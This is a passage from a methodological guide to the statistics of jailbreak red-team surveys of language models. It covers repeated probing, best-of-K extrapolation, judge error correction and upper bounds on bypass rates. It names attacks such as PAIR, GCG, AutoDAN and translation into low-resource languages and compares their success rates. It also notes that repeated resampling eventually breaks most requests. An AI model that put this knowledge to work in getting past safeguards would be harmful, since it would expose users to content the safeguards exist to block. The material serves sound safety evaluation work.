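| Plan | Design effect | Worth in independent probes | 95% margin if the rate is 5% |
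|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 requests × 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 500 requests × 2 | 1.3 | 769 | ±1.5 points |
| 100 requests × 10 | 3.7 | 270 | ±2.6 points |
| 50 requests × 20 | 6.7 | 149 | ±3.5 points |

With a fixed budget, probing each request twice loses little precision, but probing each one twenty times wastes most of the budget. Even unlimited repeats of 50 requests would give only as much precision as 50/0.3, or about 167, independent probes.

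If a request gets through once, the chance that a repeat of it also gets through is $p + \rho(1-p)$. With $p$ = 1% and $\rho$ = 0.3, that chance is 31%, about thirty times the chance for an average request. Testers can estimate $\rho$ in a pilot by resending the requests that got through and counting how many get through again.

In practice, $\rho$ varies widely. Feng and colleagues fitted curves to the success rates of individual requests for 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, and their fits imply values from about 0.06 to 0.63. With 20 repeats each, 50 requests would be worth roughly 480 independent probes at the low end of that range and 80 at the high end. The low values come from random changes to the text of requests sent to Llama-3.1-8B, and the high ones from a trained attacking model used on GPT-4.1-mini. A value measured for one attack is therefore a poor estimate of the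 value for another.

To calculate the margin correctly, testers can average the verdicts for each request and compute the standard error from those $m$ averages, as Miller recommends. This method needs a fair number of requests. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) offers a Bayesian model in which each group of related questions has its own success rate. Lowering the temperature to get steadier replies doesn't solve the problem. In another of Miller's examples, a true/false test, setting the temperature to zero removes the variation within questions but triples the variation between them, because each question then always succeeds or always fails.

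The same reasoning applies to attacks. Sending 1,000 requests through one attack may give a very precise estimate of its bypass rate but little information about other attacks.

### When to pay for repeats

Repeats make sense when new requests are expensive. If writing and checking a request costs $c_q$ and each probe costs $c_p$, the most precise bypass rate for a given sum comes from about

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c_q}{c_p}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

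probes per request. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3 and a probe costs five cents. If a specialist has to write each request at a cost of $2, the best number is about ten. If requests cost as little as probes, it is one or two. (These prices are invented.)

Repeats are also the right choice when the claim covers only a fixed list, such as the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Variance between requests then doesn't matter, because the claim doesn't extend to other requests, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from random variation in the replies. Most readers will interpret the result more broadly, so the testers should state this limit next to the number.

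Measuring best-of-K rates requires repeats, whatever resources they take, because these rates depend on how success is spread over the requests, and sending each request once doesn't reveal that spread. Ten bypasses from 1,000 requests sent once each would be consistent with both a best-of-100 rate of 1% and one of 63%.

Finally, repeats can find requests that succeed only rarely. A request that gets through 2% of the time will probably look safe after one probe, but 100 probes have an 87% chance of exposing it. *The Instability of Safety* reports that, for requests that produced any full compliance, the median expected wait was two tries. This understates the wait across all requests that can succeed, because a request with a 1% success rate has only an 18% chance of showing a success in 20 runs, so the calculation leaves out most such requests.

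A survey can serve both purposes by splitting its budget. Most probes go to distinct requests, each tried once or twice, and the rest are used to repeat a random subset many times. Testers should draw the subset before they see any verdicts, because choosing requests that have already succeeded would inflate the best-of-K rate.

### Resampling as a baseline

The spread of success over requests also explains why, with the 49 decoding settings used by Chouldechova and colleagues, the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature while the single-reply rate stayed near 0.2. In an invented example, a target at low temperature always complies with 20% of requests and never with the others. At high temperature, it complies with that same 20% on 80% of tries and with each of the others on 5% of tries.

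| Temperature | Single reply | Best of 10 | Best of 49 | $\rho$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| High | 20% | 52% | 94% | 0.56 |

At the higher temperature, easy requests are still almost as likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries. Hard requests become much more likely to do so, because raising the chance per try from zero to 5% makes a large difference over many tries.

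The requests were just as unequal in their other experiment, in which 50 tries without any attack broke 83% of Chu's 160 requests. A single try on the same requests and model had succeeded 31% of the time in Chu's own study. If every request had a 31% chance, 50 tries would break practically all of them, yet 17% held out. (The comparison is rough, since the two studies probably differed in temperature as well as in judge.)

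A report of an attack's best-of-K rate should also give the rate for the unmodified requests, using the same K, settings and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a stronger baseline. These baselines matter even for very resistant models. A plain request with a 0.1% chance of getting through on each try has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 tries, so an attack with a best-of-1,000 rate of 60% might add nothing.

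### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Sending every request 1,000 times to every model is expensive. The extrapolation formula from Feng and colleagues, introduced earlier for comparing unequal budgets, is part of their SABER method. SABER estimates how the chance of success is distributed across requests, then uses that distribution to calculate how the best-of-N rate grows with N.

The beta distribution that it assumes for these chances has a density proportional to

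$$x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}.$$

The average chance is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have chances close to zero, and a small $\beta$ means that many have chances close to one. For this distribution, $\rho$ is $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, and the values above come from applying this formula to the fits.

The next step is to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the counts. A tempting shortcut is to compute each request's observed rate and fit the curve to those, but this treats no successes in five tries as equal to no successes in 500. SABER instead uses the probability of each count. If request $i$ gets $n_i$ tries, the probability of $k_i$ successes is

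$$\Pr(k_i) = \binom{n_i}{k_i}\frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\;n_i-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(a,b)$ is the beta function, the area under $t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}$ between 0 and 1. The program multiplies these probabilities over all requests and looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the product largest. Since each request enters with its own $n_i$, the numbers of tries may differ. At least some requests need two or more tries, because with one try each the product depends only on the average chance and can't separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$.

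The growth of the best-of-N rate then follows. A request with chance $x$ survives $N$ tries with probability $(1-x)^N$. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken, and for large $N$

$$1-\text{best-of-}N \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The reason for the power of $N$ is that the requests left after many tries are mostly those with chances below about $1/N$, and the beta distribution puts a share of requests proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$ there. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, ten times as many tries leave 40% of the unbroken requests unbroken. With $\alpha$ = 1, they leave 10%.

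The constant in front of $N^{-\alpha}$ depends on $\beta$, which adds a second source of error. The testers have already measured the best-of-$n$ rate, so they can write the same equation for $n$ and divide one equation by the other. The constant cancels, leaving the extrapolation formula given earlier, with only $\alpha$ to fit.

The mean error of 1.66 percentage points reported earlier covers all 12 combinations. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the errors in its results table average 1.66.) The largest error was about six points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

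The best split between repeats and requests is different for fitting the curve than for measuring an average. In a simulation with 10,000 probes, Feng and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ most precisely with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests. Their real data weakly support the same number of tries. With roughly 800 probes, the mean error was 2.98 points for ten tries on 80 requests, 3.46 for 20 tries on 40 requests, and 3.42 for five tries on 159 requests.

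Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already fitted the same kind of model to jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems. They compared it with the common practice of fitting a straight line to success rates on logarithmic axes. That method treats the rates for different numbers of tries as separate observations, although they all come from the same replies, and it often predicted success rates above 100%. The beta model gave the most accurate predictions across their datasets.

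They also divided their budget unevenly, always giving the next try to a request with the fewest successes so far. This is sensible because requests that succeed 25% and 75% of the time will both succeed at least once within a few dozen tries, so only harder requests affect the long run. But the benefit was difficult to isolate in their real data, and it would probably be small on a well-defended model, where nearly every request has zero successes and the rule just takes them in turn. Pooling the probes into a bypass rate would also bias the result, as stopping at each request's first success does.

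### Models that change places

Models can change rank as the number of tries grows, just as the attacks in the previous section did. The table shows the best-of-N rates calculated from two of SABER's fits, for random text changes scored by HarmBench's own judge.

| Tries per request | GPT-4.1-mini ($\alpha$ = 0.37, $\beta$ = 2.14) | Llama-3.1-8B ($\alpha$ = 0.81, $\beta$ = 14.31) |
|---:|---:|---:|
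| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 100 | 77% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 97% |

On a single try, GPT-4.1-mini looks almost three times as weak as Llama. The curves cross at about 50 tries, and by 1,000 tries Llama has fewer unbroken requests. The measured bypass rates at 1,000 tries confirm this, at 92.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 97.6% for Llama. GPT-4.1-mini complies readily with some requests and resists others, whereas Llama has a small chance of complying with nearly any request on each try.

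Both rankings are correct. The single-try ranking suits an operator who suspends accounts after a few suspicious messages, and the other suits one who can't stop an attacker from trying many times. A survey that publishes only one bypass rate for each model would hide the disagreement, so reporting rates for at least two numbers of tries is worthwhile.

### Where the fit breaks down

SABER fails completely when every count is zero. The probability of seeing no success in $n$ tries on a request is the average of $(1-x)^n$, which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. No positive $\alpha$ fits best, so the fitting program lowers it until it reaches a software limit. SABER then predicts a best-of-N rate of practically 0% for any N, which is no more informative than dividing zero by the number of probes. Testers with clustered zero counts need an upper bound instead. A handful of bypasses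 helps only a little, because $\alpha$ then depends on two or three requests.

Even with plenty of successes, the beta distribution may have the wrong shape. It fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. The poor fits tended to have too many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share $\pi$ of requests can never succeed, so the best-of-N rate levels off at $1-\pi$. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, needed such a term because many requests never succeeded in 100 tries.

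A run of 100 failures can't show that a request is unbreakable. A request with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but it will almost certainly succeed within 10,000 tries. Two teams with the same data from 100 tries per request could choose different values of $\pi$, fit the data about equally well, and make very different forecasts for an attacker who keeps trying.

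### Success on every try

Best-of-K counts a request as broken if any try succeeds. Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite measure, which counts it only if all $k$ tries succeed. For repeated tries on the target, the two rates are

$$\text{any of } k:\; 1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-x)^k\bigr], \qquad \text{all of } k:\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[x^k\bigr].$$

Both rates equal the ordinary bypass rate at $k$ = 1. As $k$ grows, the best-of-$k$ rate rises towards the share of requests that can ever succeed, and the rate of success on all $k$ tries falls towards the share that always do. In the invented high-temperature example above, the ordinary bypass rate is 20%, the best-of-10 rate is 52%, and the rate of success on all ten tries is 2%. If every request either always or never succeeded, all three would be 20%.

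In the paper's experiments, requiring ten successes instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. The whole drop came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same replies, since the rate didn't fall at all when the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero. The drop is therefore evidence about the judge and not about how consistently the target complies, although the paper argues that it shows published jailbreaks are less reliable than they look. The size of the experiment is also unclear. An appendix gives 1,000 prompts, while the discussion of results mentions a set of ten, in which one changed verdict would move the rate by ten points.

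Success on every try could matter to an attacker who needs a jailbreak to work at each step of a long task with no chance to retry, or who wants to pass it on to people who will use it only once. But the rate of success on every try is a bad headline number for a safety survey. A model that complies half the time with any harmful request would score 0.1% on the all-of-ten measure, even though anyone could get an answer from it within a few tries.

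### Forecasting the worst request

SABER predicts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same requests. A developer may worry more about untested requests, since millions of users will send new ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used repeats to estimate how dangerous the worst of these new requests might be.

Their method starts with the success probability of each tested query, which they call its elicitation probability. It converts each probability $x$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln x)$, and keeps only the ten highest. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to the score that only one query in $n$ would exceed. Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for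 the worst of $n$ queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has a success probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10%. If $x$ is the success probability, $-\ln x$ halves from 4.6 to 2.3 as the number of queries grows tenfold. If the line holds, it halves again with every further tenfold increase. The worst of 10,000 queries should succeed about 32% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 56%.

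Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 5% would fall within it if the true value was 0.5% or 50%. But a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did worse, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

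For most of these tests, the researchers computed the probability of a specific harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities. Testers outside the company usually can't do this and must count successes over many replies. In a smaller experiment that counted successes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 replies for each of 10,000 queries. Their forecasts of the worst query's success probability were off by 0.17 on average. They point out that testers could save money by dropping queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, since only the top ten affect the line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines a more efficient way of estimating each query's risk with similar forecasts for unseen queries.

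These forecasts assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, which won't hold when attackers adapt to a model's refusals. They also need about ten queries with a measurable success rate. When fewer than ten had produced a success after 100 replies each, Jones and colleagues went up to 500 replies per query. Even that may not produce enough measurable rates to fit a line for today's best-defended models.

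## Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

More probes reduce random error but don't correct the judge's mistakes. A real bypass here is a reply that careful human reviewers would count as a bypass under the success criterion chosen before the survey. The judge's sensitivity, $q$, is the share of real bypasses that it flags, and its false positive rate, $f$, is the share of all other replies that it flags. (Some papers give the specificity instead, which is $1-f$.)

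If the true rate is $p$, the judge flags a share $q$ of the probes that are real bypasses and a share $f$ of the remaining $1-p$. The observed rate is then, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = q\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

In a hypothetical survey, the true bypass rate is 0.2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If 10,000 probes produce 20 real bypasses, the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags about 100 of the other 9,980 replies. The observed rate is therefore 1.18%, almost six times the true rate, and about 85% of the flagged replies are errors. If the true rate were 50%, the observed rate with the same judge would be 45.5%, and only about 1% of the flags would be wrong.

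The judge is no worse in the first case, but it has far more harmless replies to misclassify. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.1%, the observed rate falls only from 1.18% to 1.09%, so a real improvement in safety is almost invisible. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. This judge classifies 99.0% of the 10,000 replies correctly, while a judge that never flagged anything would get 99.8% right.

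### Equal models, unequal scores

If the judge made these errors at the same rates on every model, the ranking could still be correct, because the observed rate would still rise with the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the error rates differ. Two models both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the observed rate is 0.46 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, against 90% and 30% on the second.

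At low bypass rates, a much smaller difference in the judge's error rates is enough to make two equally resistant models look different. Suppose both models have a true bypass rate of 0.2% and the judge catches 90% of real bypasses on each, but its false positive rate is 0.5% on one and 1.5% on the other. The observed bypass rates are then 0.68% and 1.68%. The second model's rate appears about two and a half times as high, although the judge is at least 98% accurate on both.

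Chouldechova and colleagues point to real cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made such errors on other models. Judge models may also favour text from their own model family. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success rates depend on reply length, which could be another sign of judge error.

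### Eight attacks and three judges

The translation attack described earlier, which one judge scored at 96.0% and another at 2.7%, was part of a wider experiment. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time, and scored the results with three judges. Two of them, the keyword judge and the language model Qwen3-30B, were described earlier. Qwen3-30B is called the rubric judge below because it marks replies against written criteria. The third judge is a classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Each percentage below covers 150 pairs of request and model.

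| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (repeated rephrasing) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search for a prompt) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasive rewording) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
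| In-context attack (harmful examples first) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation ranks first under two judges and last under the third. No judge is consistently the strictest. The classifier scores translation far higher than the rubric judge does, but DeepInception far lower. Even the keyword judge is sometimes stricter than the rubric judge. On Vicuna, it counted PAP as succeeding on 46 of the 50 requests, while the rubric judge counted all 50 and gave each the highest possible mark. That perfect score is somewhat suspect because the rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive rewordings.

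All three judges ranked the models in the same order, with Llama 2 the most resistant and Vicuna the least, which is somewhat reassuring for a survey of models. The gaps between models varied more from judge to judge. Averaged over the eight attacks, the attack success rate was 3 points higher for Qwen3 than for Llama 2 according to the classifier, and 13 points higher according to the rubric judge.

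In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8. On a single try, none of the judges had counted a success for any request. Over 100 tries, the keyword judge found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the rubric judge for 50%. An informal manual review put the figure at about 42%. Some of the replies counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Repetition therefore seems to draw harmful replies from a model that refuses at first, but Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the rise comes from garbled replies wrongly counted as successes.

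Changing the protocol could reverse a result even with the same judge. On Vicuna, under the rubric judge, rewriting scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. Rewriting had run five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had produced one reply. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five candidate replies, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five searches to one, so the researchers don't attribute the whole swing to the number of replies.

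They did not repeat the full experiment, so they claim no statistical significance. The 42% rests on subjective judgement, and they had no independent human labels to validate the rubric judge. They also warn that two judges who define success differently may disagree and both be right.

### Comparing judges with people

Human labels can show which verdicts are wrong. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They kept only replies that an automatic judge had flagged, and human labellers read 6,642 of them. The labellers found 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints this share as 78%, but it also reports fewer replies at each higher level of harm, which is only possible if the harmful ones are the minority.)

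The researchers then gave four other judges a balanced set, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each pairing of model and attack. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

Judges do better over a whole survey than "coin flip" suggests, because most replies are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This test had removed nearly all of those. But a low bypass rate depends on the hard cases. The labels also can't show how many bypasses the first judge missed, since nobody read the replies it didn't flag.

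Judges can also miss bypasses. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 replies to eight judge models, which reported compliance rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, found no compliance, while the reference judge found 128 cases. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the replies because most were clear refusals.

The three judges with the lowest compliance rates were all small models (8 or 9 billion parameters), and they mostly labeled compliant replies "evasive". The instructions defined evasive replies as those that deflect into fiction or educational overviews without harmful detail. Several attacks ask for the harmful detail as fiction or an educational overview, and the small judges seem to have reacted to that form. Among the other judges, the highest compliance rate was two to three times the lowest.

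Bin Safi recommends printing how many replies each judge put in each category, which takes no extra effort and makes an empty category obvious. The formal version of this check works only if another judge labels at least 10% of replies as compliant, so it doesn't work for a model whose bypass rate is 1%.

Better instructions may reduce disagreement between judge models. For each request, *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the points a useful answer would contain, 4.3 on average, and asks the judge only whether each is present. This cut the variance between judge models by at least 76%. Some of the attacks tested had published success rates above 90%, but none scored more than about 30% on *GuidedBench*. That score is the average share of points covered, so part of the drop comes from the change in how success is defined.

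### How best-of-K multiplies false positives

When computing a best-of-K rate, the judge has $K$ chances per request to make a mistake. If no reply is harmful and false positives are independent, the share of requests with at least one flag follows the best-of-K formula, with the false positive rate $f$ in place of $p$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% false positive rate over 50 replies gives 39.5%. At a rate of 0.1% and 1,000 replies, a perfectly safe model would score 63%. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same requests, so the share should grow more slowly than the formula suggests, though it can still be large.

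*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case of this kind. On one small model, Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are really harmful and errors are independent, the chance that a request got at least one harmful reply is 22% with one flagged reply and 92% with ten. For a best-of-K rate, people can read each request's flagged replies until they confirm a harmful one or have read them all.

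### Correcting the observed rate

When $q$ and $f$ are known, the first equation can be solved for the true rate:

$$\tilde p = \frac{\hat p - f}{q - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. In the first example, it corrects the observed 1.18% to 0.18/89, or 0.2%, which is the true rate.

Testers have to estimate $q$ and $f$ from replies that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large mainly because the estimate of the test's false positive rate came from only 32 people known not to have HIV.

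The formula for the variance shows where the uncertainty comes from. If people have labelled $m_1$ real bypasses and $m_0$ other replies,

$$\text{Var}(\tilde p) \approx \frac{1}{(q-f)^2}\left[\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\tilde p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \tilde p^{\,2}\,\frac{q(1-q)}{m_1}\right].$$

The three terms come from the survey, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. When $\tilde p$ is small, the sensitivity term almost vanishes, while the false positive term keeps nearly its full size. Suppose the 10,000-probe survey has 1,000 labelled non-bypasses, ten of which the judge flagged, and 100 labelled bypasses. The corrected rate is 0.2% with a standard error of 0.37 points. The false positive term accounts for about 89% of the variance, so even an unlimited number of probes would barely reduce the standard error. Reducing that term's contribution to 0.1 points would take about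 12,500 labelled non-bypasses.

An antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had this problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) gives the counts: 50 positive results among 3,330 people, and two false positives among 401 samples known to be negative. Two in 401 is a false positive rate of 0.5%, but it is compatible with a rate as high as 1.8%, which would produce about 60 positives in the survey even if nobody had been infected. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data alone can't rule out a true prevalence of 0%. The original team had reported 2.75%, with an interval from 2.01% to 3.49%.

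For judge models, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt an interval that includes all three terms, with small adjustments for limited samples. In simulations it contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did. They also work out how to divide the human labels, at about

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-q}}.$$

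In the example, that is about 26 non-bypasses for every real bypass.

Repeats of the same request need a further step. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates it with a judge model that compared reviews of scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program resampled whole papers, redrew the judge's error rates to reflect their uncertainty, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A jailbreak survey can do the same by resampling whole requests. The method fails if people found no false positives in the labelled sample, because every redraw of $f$ is then also zero.

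### One correction for all models?

Measuring the judge's errors once and reusing the measurements for every model would save labour. Lee and colleagues allow this, assuming that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the reply is truly a success. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly reusing the measurements can go wrong.

Fiedler compared two models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma trailed by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them, and the shared correction amplified the resulting gap. Correcting each model with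 its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from about 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting $q-f$ for each model, along with the difference between models. The difference is a useful warning sign, but on mathematics questions it was not clearly above zero, even though the shared correction produced a confident gap between two nearly equal models. Jailbreak surveys compare models at much lower rates, where small differences in $f$ matter more, so each target needs its own human labels.

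### When the corrected rate is negative

If the observed rate is below the estimated false positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. With 10 flags in 2,000 probes and the same $q$ and $f$ as before, the corrected rate is −0.56%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that this happens often in practice.

A negative corrected rate can result from bad luck in one of the samples or from an estimate of $f$ that doesn't fit this target. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, suggest that it may be better not to correct until the reason is clear. The testers should check whether the labelled replies came from the same target, attacks and version of the judge. If they did, testers usually report zero as the estimate, but the upper end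 of the interval is the informative number. Anyone averaging several corrected rates should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros raises the average.

A Bayesian estimate avoids negative values by starting from a distribution of plausible rates between 0% and 100%. In simulations by Flor and colleagues, its intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as did the interval that Lee and colleagues adapted. Several traditional intervals contained it far less often. But the true rates in those simulations were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as the Bayesian method assumed. That assumption is unrealistic for a well-defended model, and with little data it will pull the estimate upwards.

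### Auditing every target

At low rates, there is a better use for human labels than measuring $f$ precisely. Flagged replies are few, so people can read all of them and remove the false positives directly. They then read a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many bypasses the judge missed. If the judge flagged $s$ of $n$ replies, people confirmed $t$ of those, and they found $k$ bypasses among $m$ unflagged replies, the estimate is

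$$\frac{1}{n}\left[t + (n-s)\,\frac{k}{m}\right].$$

Here is how that might look for the invented survey.

| Judge's verdict | Replies | Read by people | Real bypasses found | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bypass | 118 | 118 | 18 | 18 |
| No bypass | 9,882 | 500 | 1 | about 20 |

The estimated rate is 0.38%. If the sample had contained no missed bypass, it would have been 0.18%. A single reply out of 500 doubles the result because it stands for about 20 others, so the sample of unflagged replies is the weak point of the audit. (A sample with no misses still leaves room for some, which the bound in the next section has to allow for.)

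Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes the estimate steadier. Suppose a second judge flags 200 of the 9,882 replies. People can read all 200, plus a random 300 of the rest, and weight each group by its size. Each miss among the 200 then has a weight of one. Bin Safi used a weighted sample of this kind, in which people put compliance at 27.1% and the reference judge put it at 16.5% on the same replies. But uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, and the 99 labelled replies carried only as much information as about 59 from a simple random sample.

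A serious alternative is to ignore the judge and read a random sample of replies. Lee and colleagues compare this with using the same number of labels to correct a judge that has scored an unlimited number of replies. By their formula, if the judge is right 99% of the time on both kinds of reply, correcting it is more precise than ignoring it only when the true rate is above about 1%. The audit avoids this loss of precision at low rates because it uses the judge only to find replies worth reading.

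The reviewers should see the original request and the reply, but not the target's name or the judge's verdict. Flagged and unflagged replies should be mixed, because reviewers who receive them separately may expect bypasses in one group and refusals in the other. Blinding isn't perfect, since some models have a recognisable style.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Two of Bin Safi's reviewers agreed on 85.0% of the replies they both read, and reviewers agreed with the reference judge on less than half of the replies it had labeled evasive. In the example above, wrongly marking one refusal as a bypass would double the estimated rate, so a second reviewer should confirm every reply marked as a bypass before it counts.

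When a survey produces thousands of flagged replies, people can read a random sample of those too, drawn separately for each target, and scale up the results. Nguyen and colleagues also advise storing the judge's exact version, instructions and raw scores. If any of these changes during the survey, the testers should run the new judge on all the saved replies and read whatever it newly flags.

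## Bounding the rate when no bypass was seen

After people check the verdicts, some targets may have no confirmed bypasses. For these, testers should report an upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest true bypass rate at which seeing no bypasses would still be plausible.

Suppose the true bypass rate is $u$. The probability that $n$ independent probes all fail is $(1-u)^n$, which shrinks as $u$ grows. The exact one-sided 95% bound is the value of $u$ at which this probability reaches 5%:

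$$(1-u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

In the invented survey of models A, B and C, A had no bypasses in 60 probes, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% on its bypass rate. B had none in 600, which gives 0.50%. If A's true rate were above 4.9%, fewer than one in twenty surveys of 60 probes would find no bypasses. Testers who always publish this bound will therefore publish one that is too low in at most 5% of surveys.

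The same reasoning applies to a target with some bypasses. C had three in 600 probes, so its bound is 1.3%, the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing three or fewer. A tied for the lowest observed bypass rate but has the highest bound of the three targets. A's test was too short to show that it resists jailbreaks better than C, but the higher bound isn't evidence that A is weaker.

For a quick estimate, take logarithms of both sides. This gives $n\ln(1-u) = \ln 0.05 = -2.996$, and $\ln(1-u)$ is close to $-u$ when $u$ is small, so

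$$u \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons to apply it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and advised using it for samples of more than 30 patients. With 10 clean probes, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. With 60, the two differ by about 0.1 percentage points.

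### How many clean probes a claim needs

Testers can also start from the bound they hope to support and calculate how many probes they need. The last column shows the number of probes for a plan that allows one bypass.

| Upper bound on the rate | Clean probes needed | Probes needed with one bypass allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

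Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many probes. The number of different requests often limits the bound more than the number of probes does. Sending each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests once can't support a bound below 3.0%, and HarmBench's 510 requests can't support one below 0.59%. At the invented prices used earlier, $2 to write a request and five cents to send it, 29,956 different requests would cost about $60,000 to write and $1,500 to send.

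A model's true bypass rate must be well below the bound for the model to have a fair chance of passing. When testers use 299 probes to rule out a rate of 1%, a model with a true rate of 0.5% shows no bypass only 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.1% shows none 74% of the time. Testers who expect a rate near 0.5% should plan a larger survey that allows for a few bypasses.

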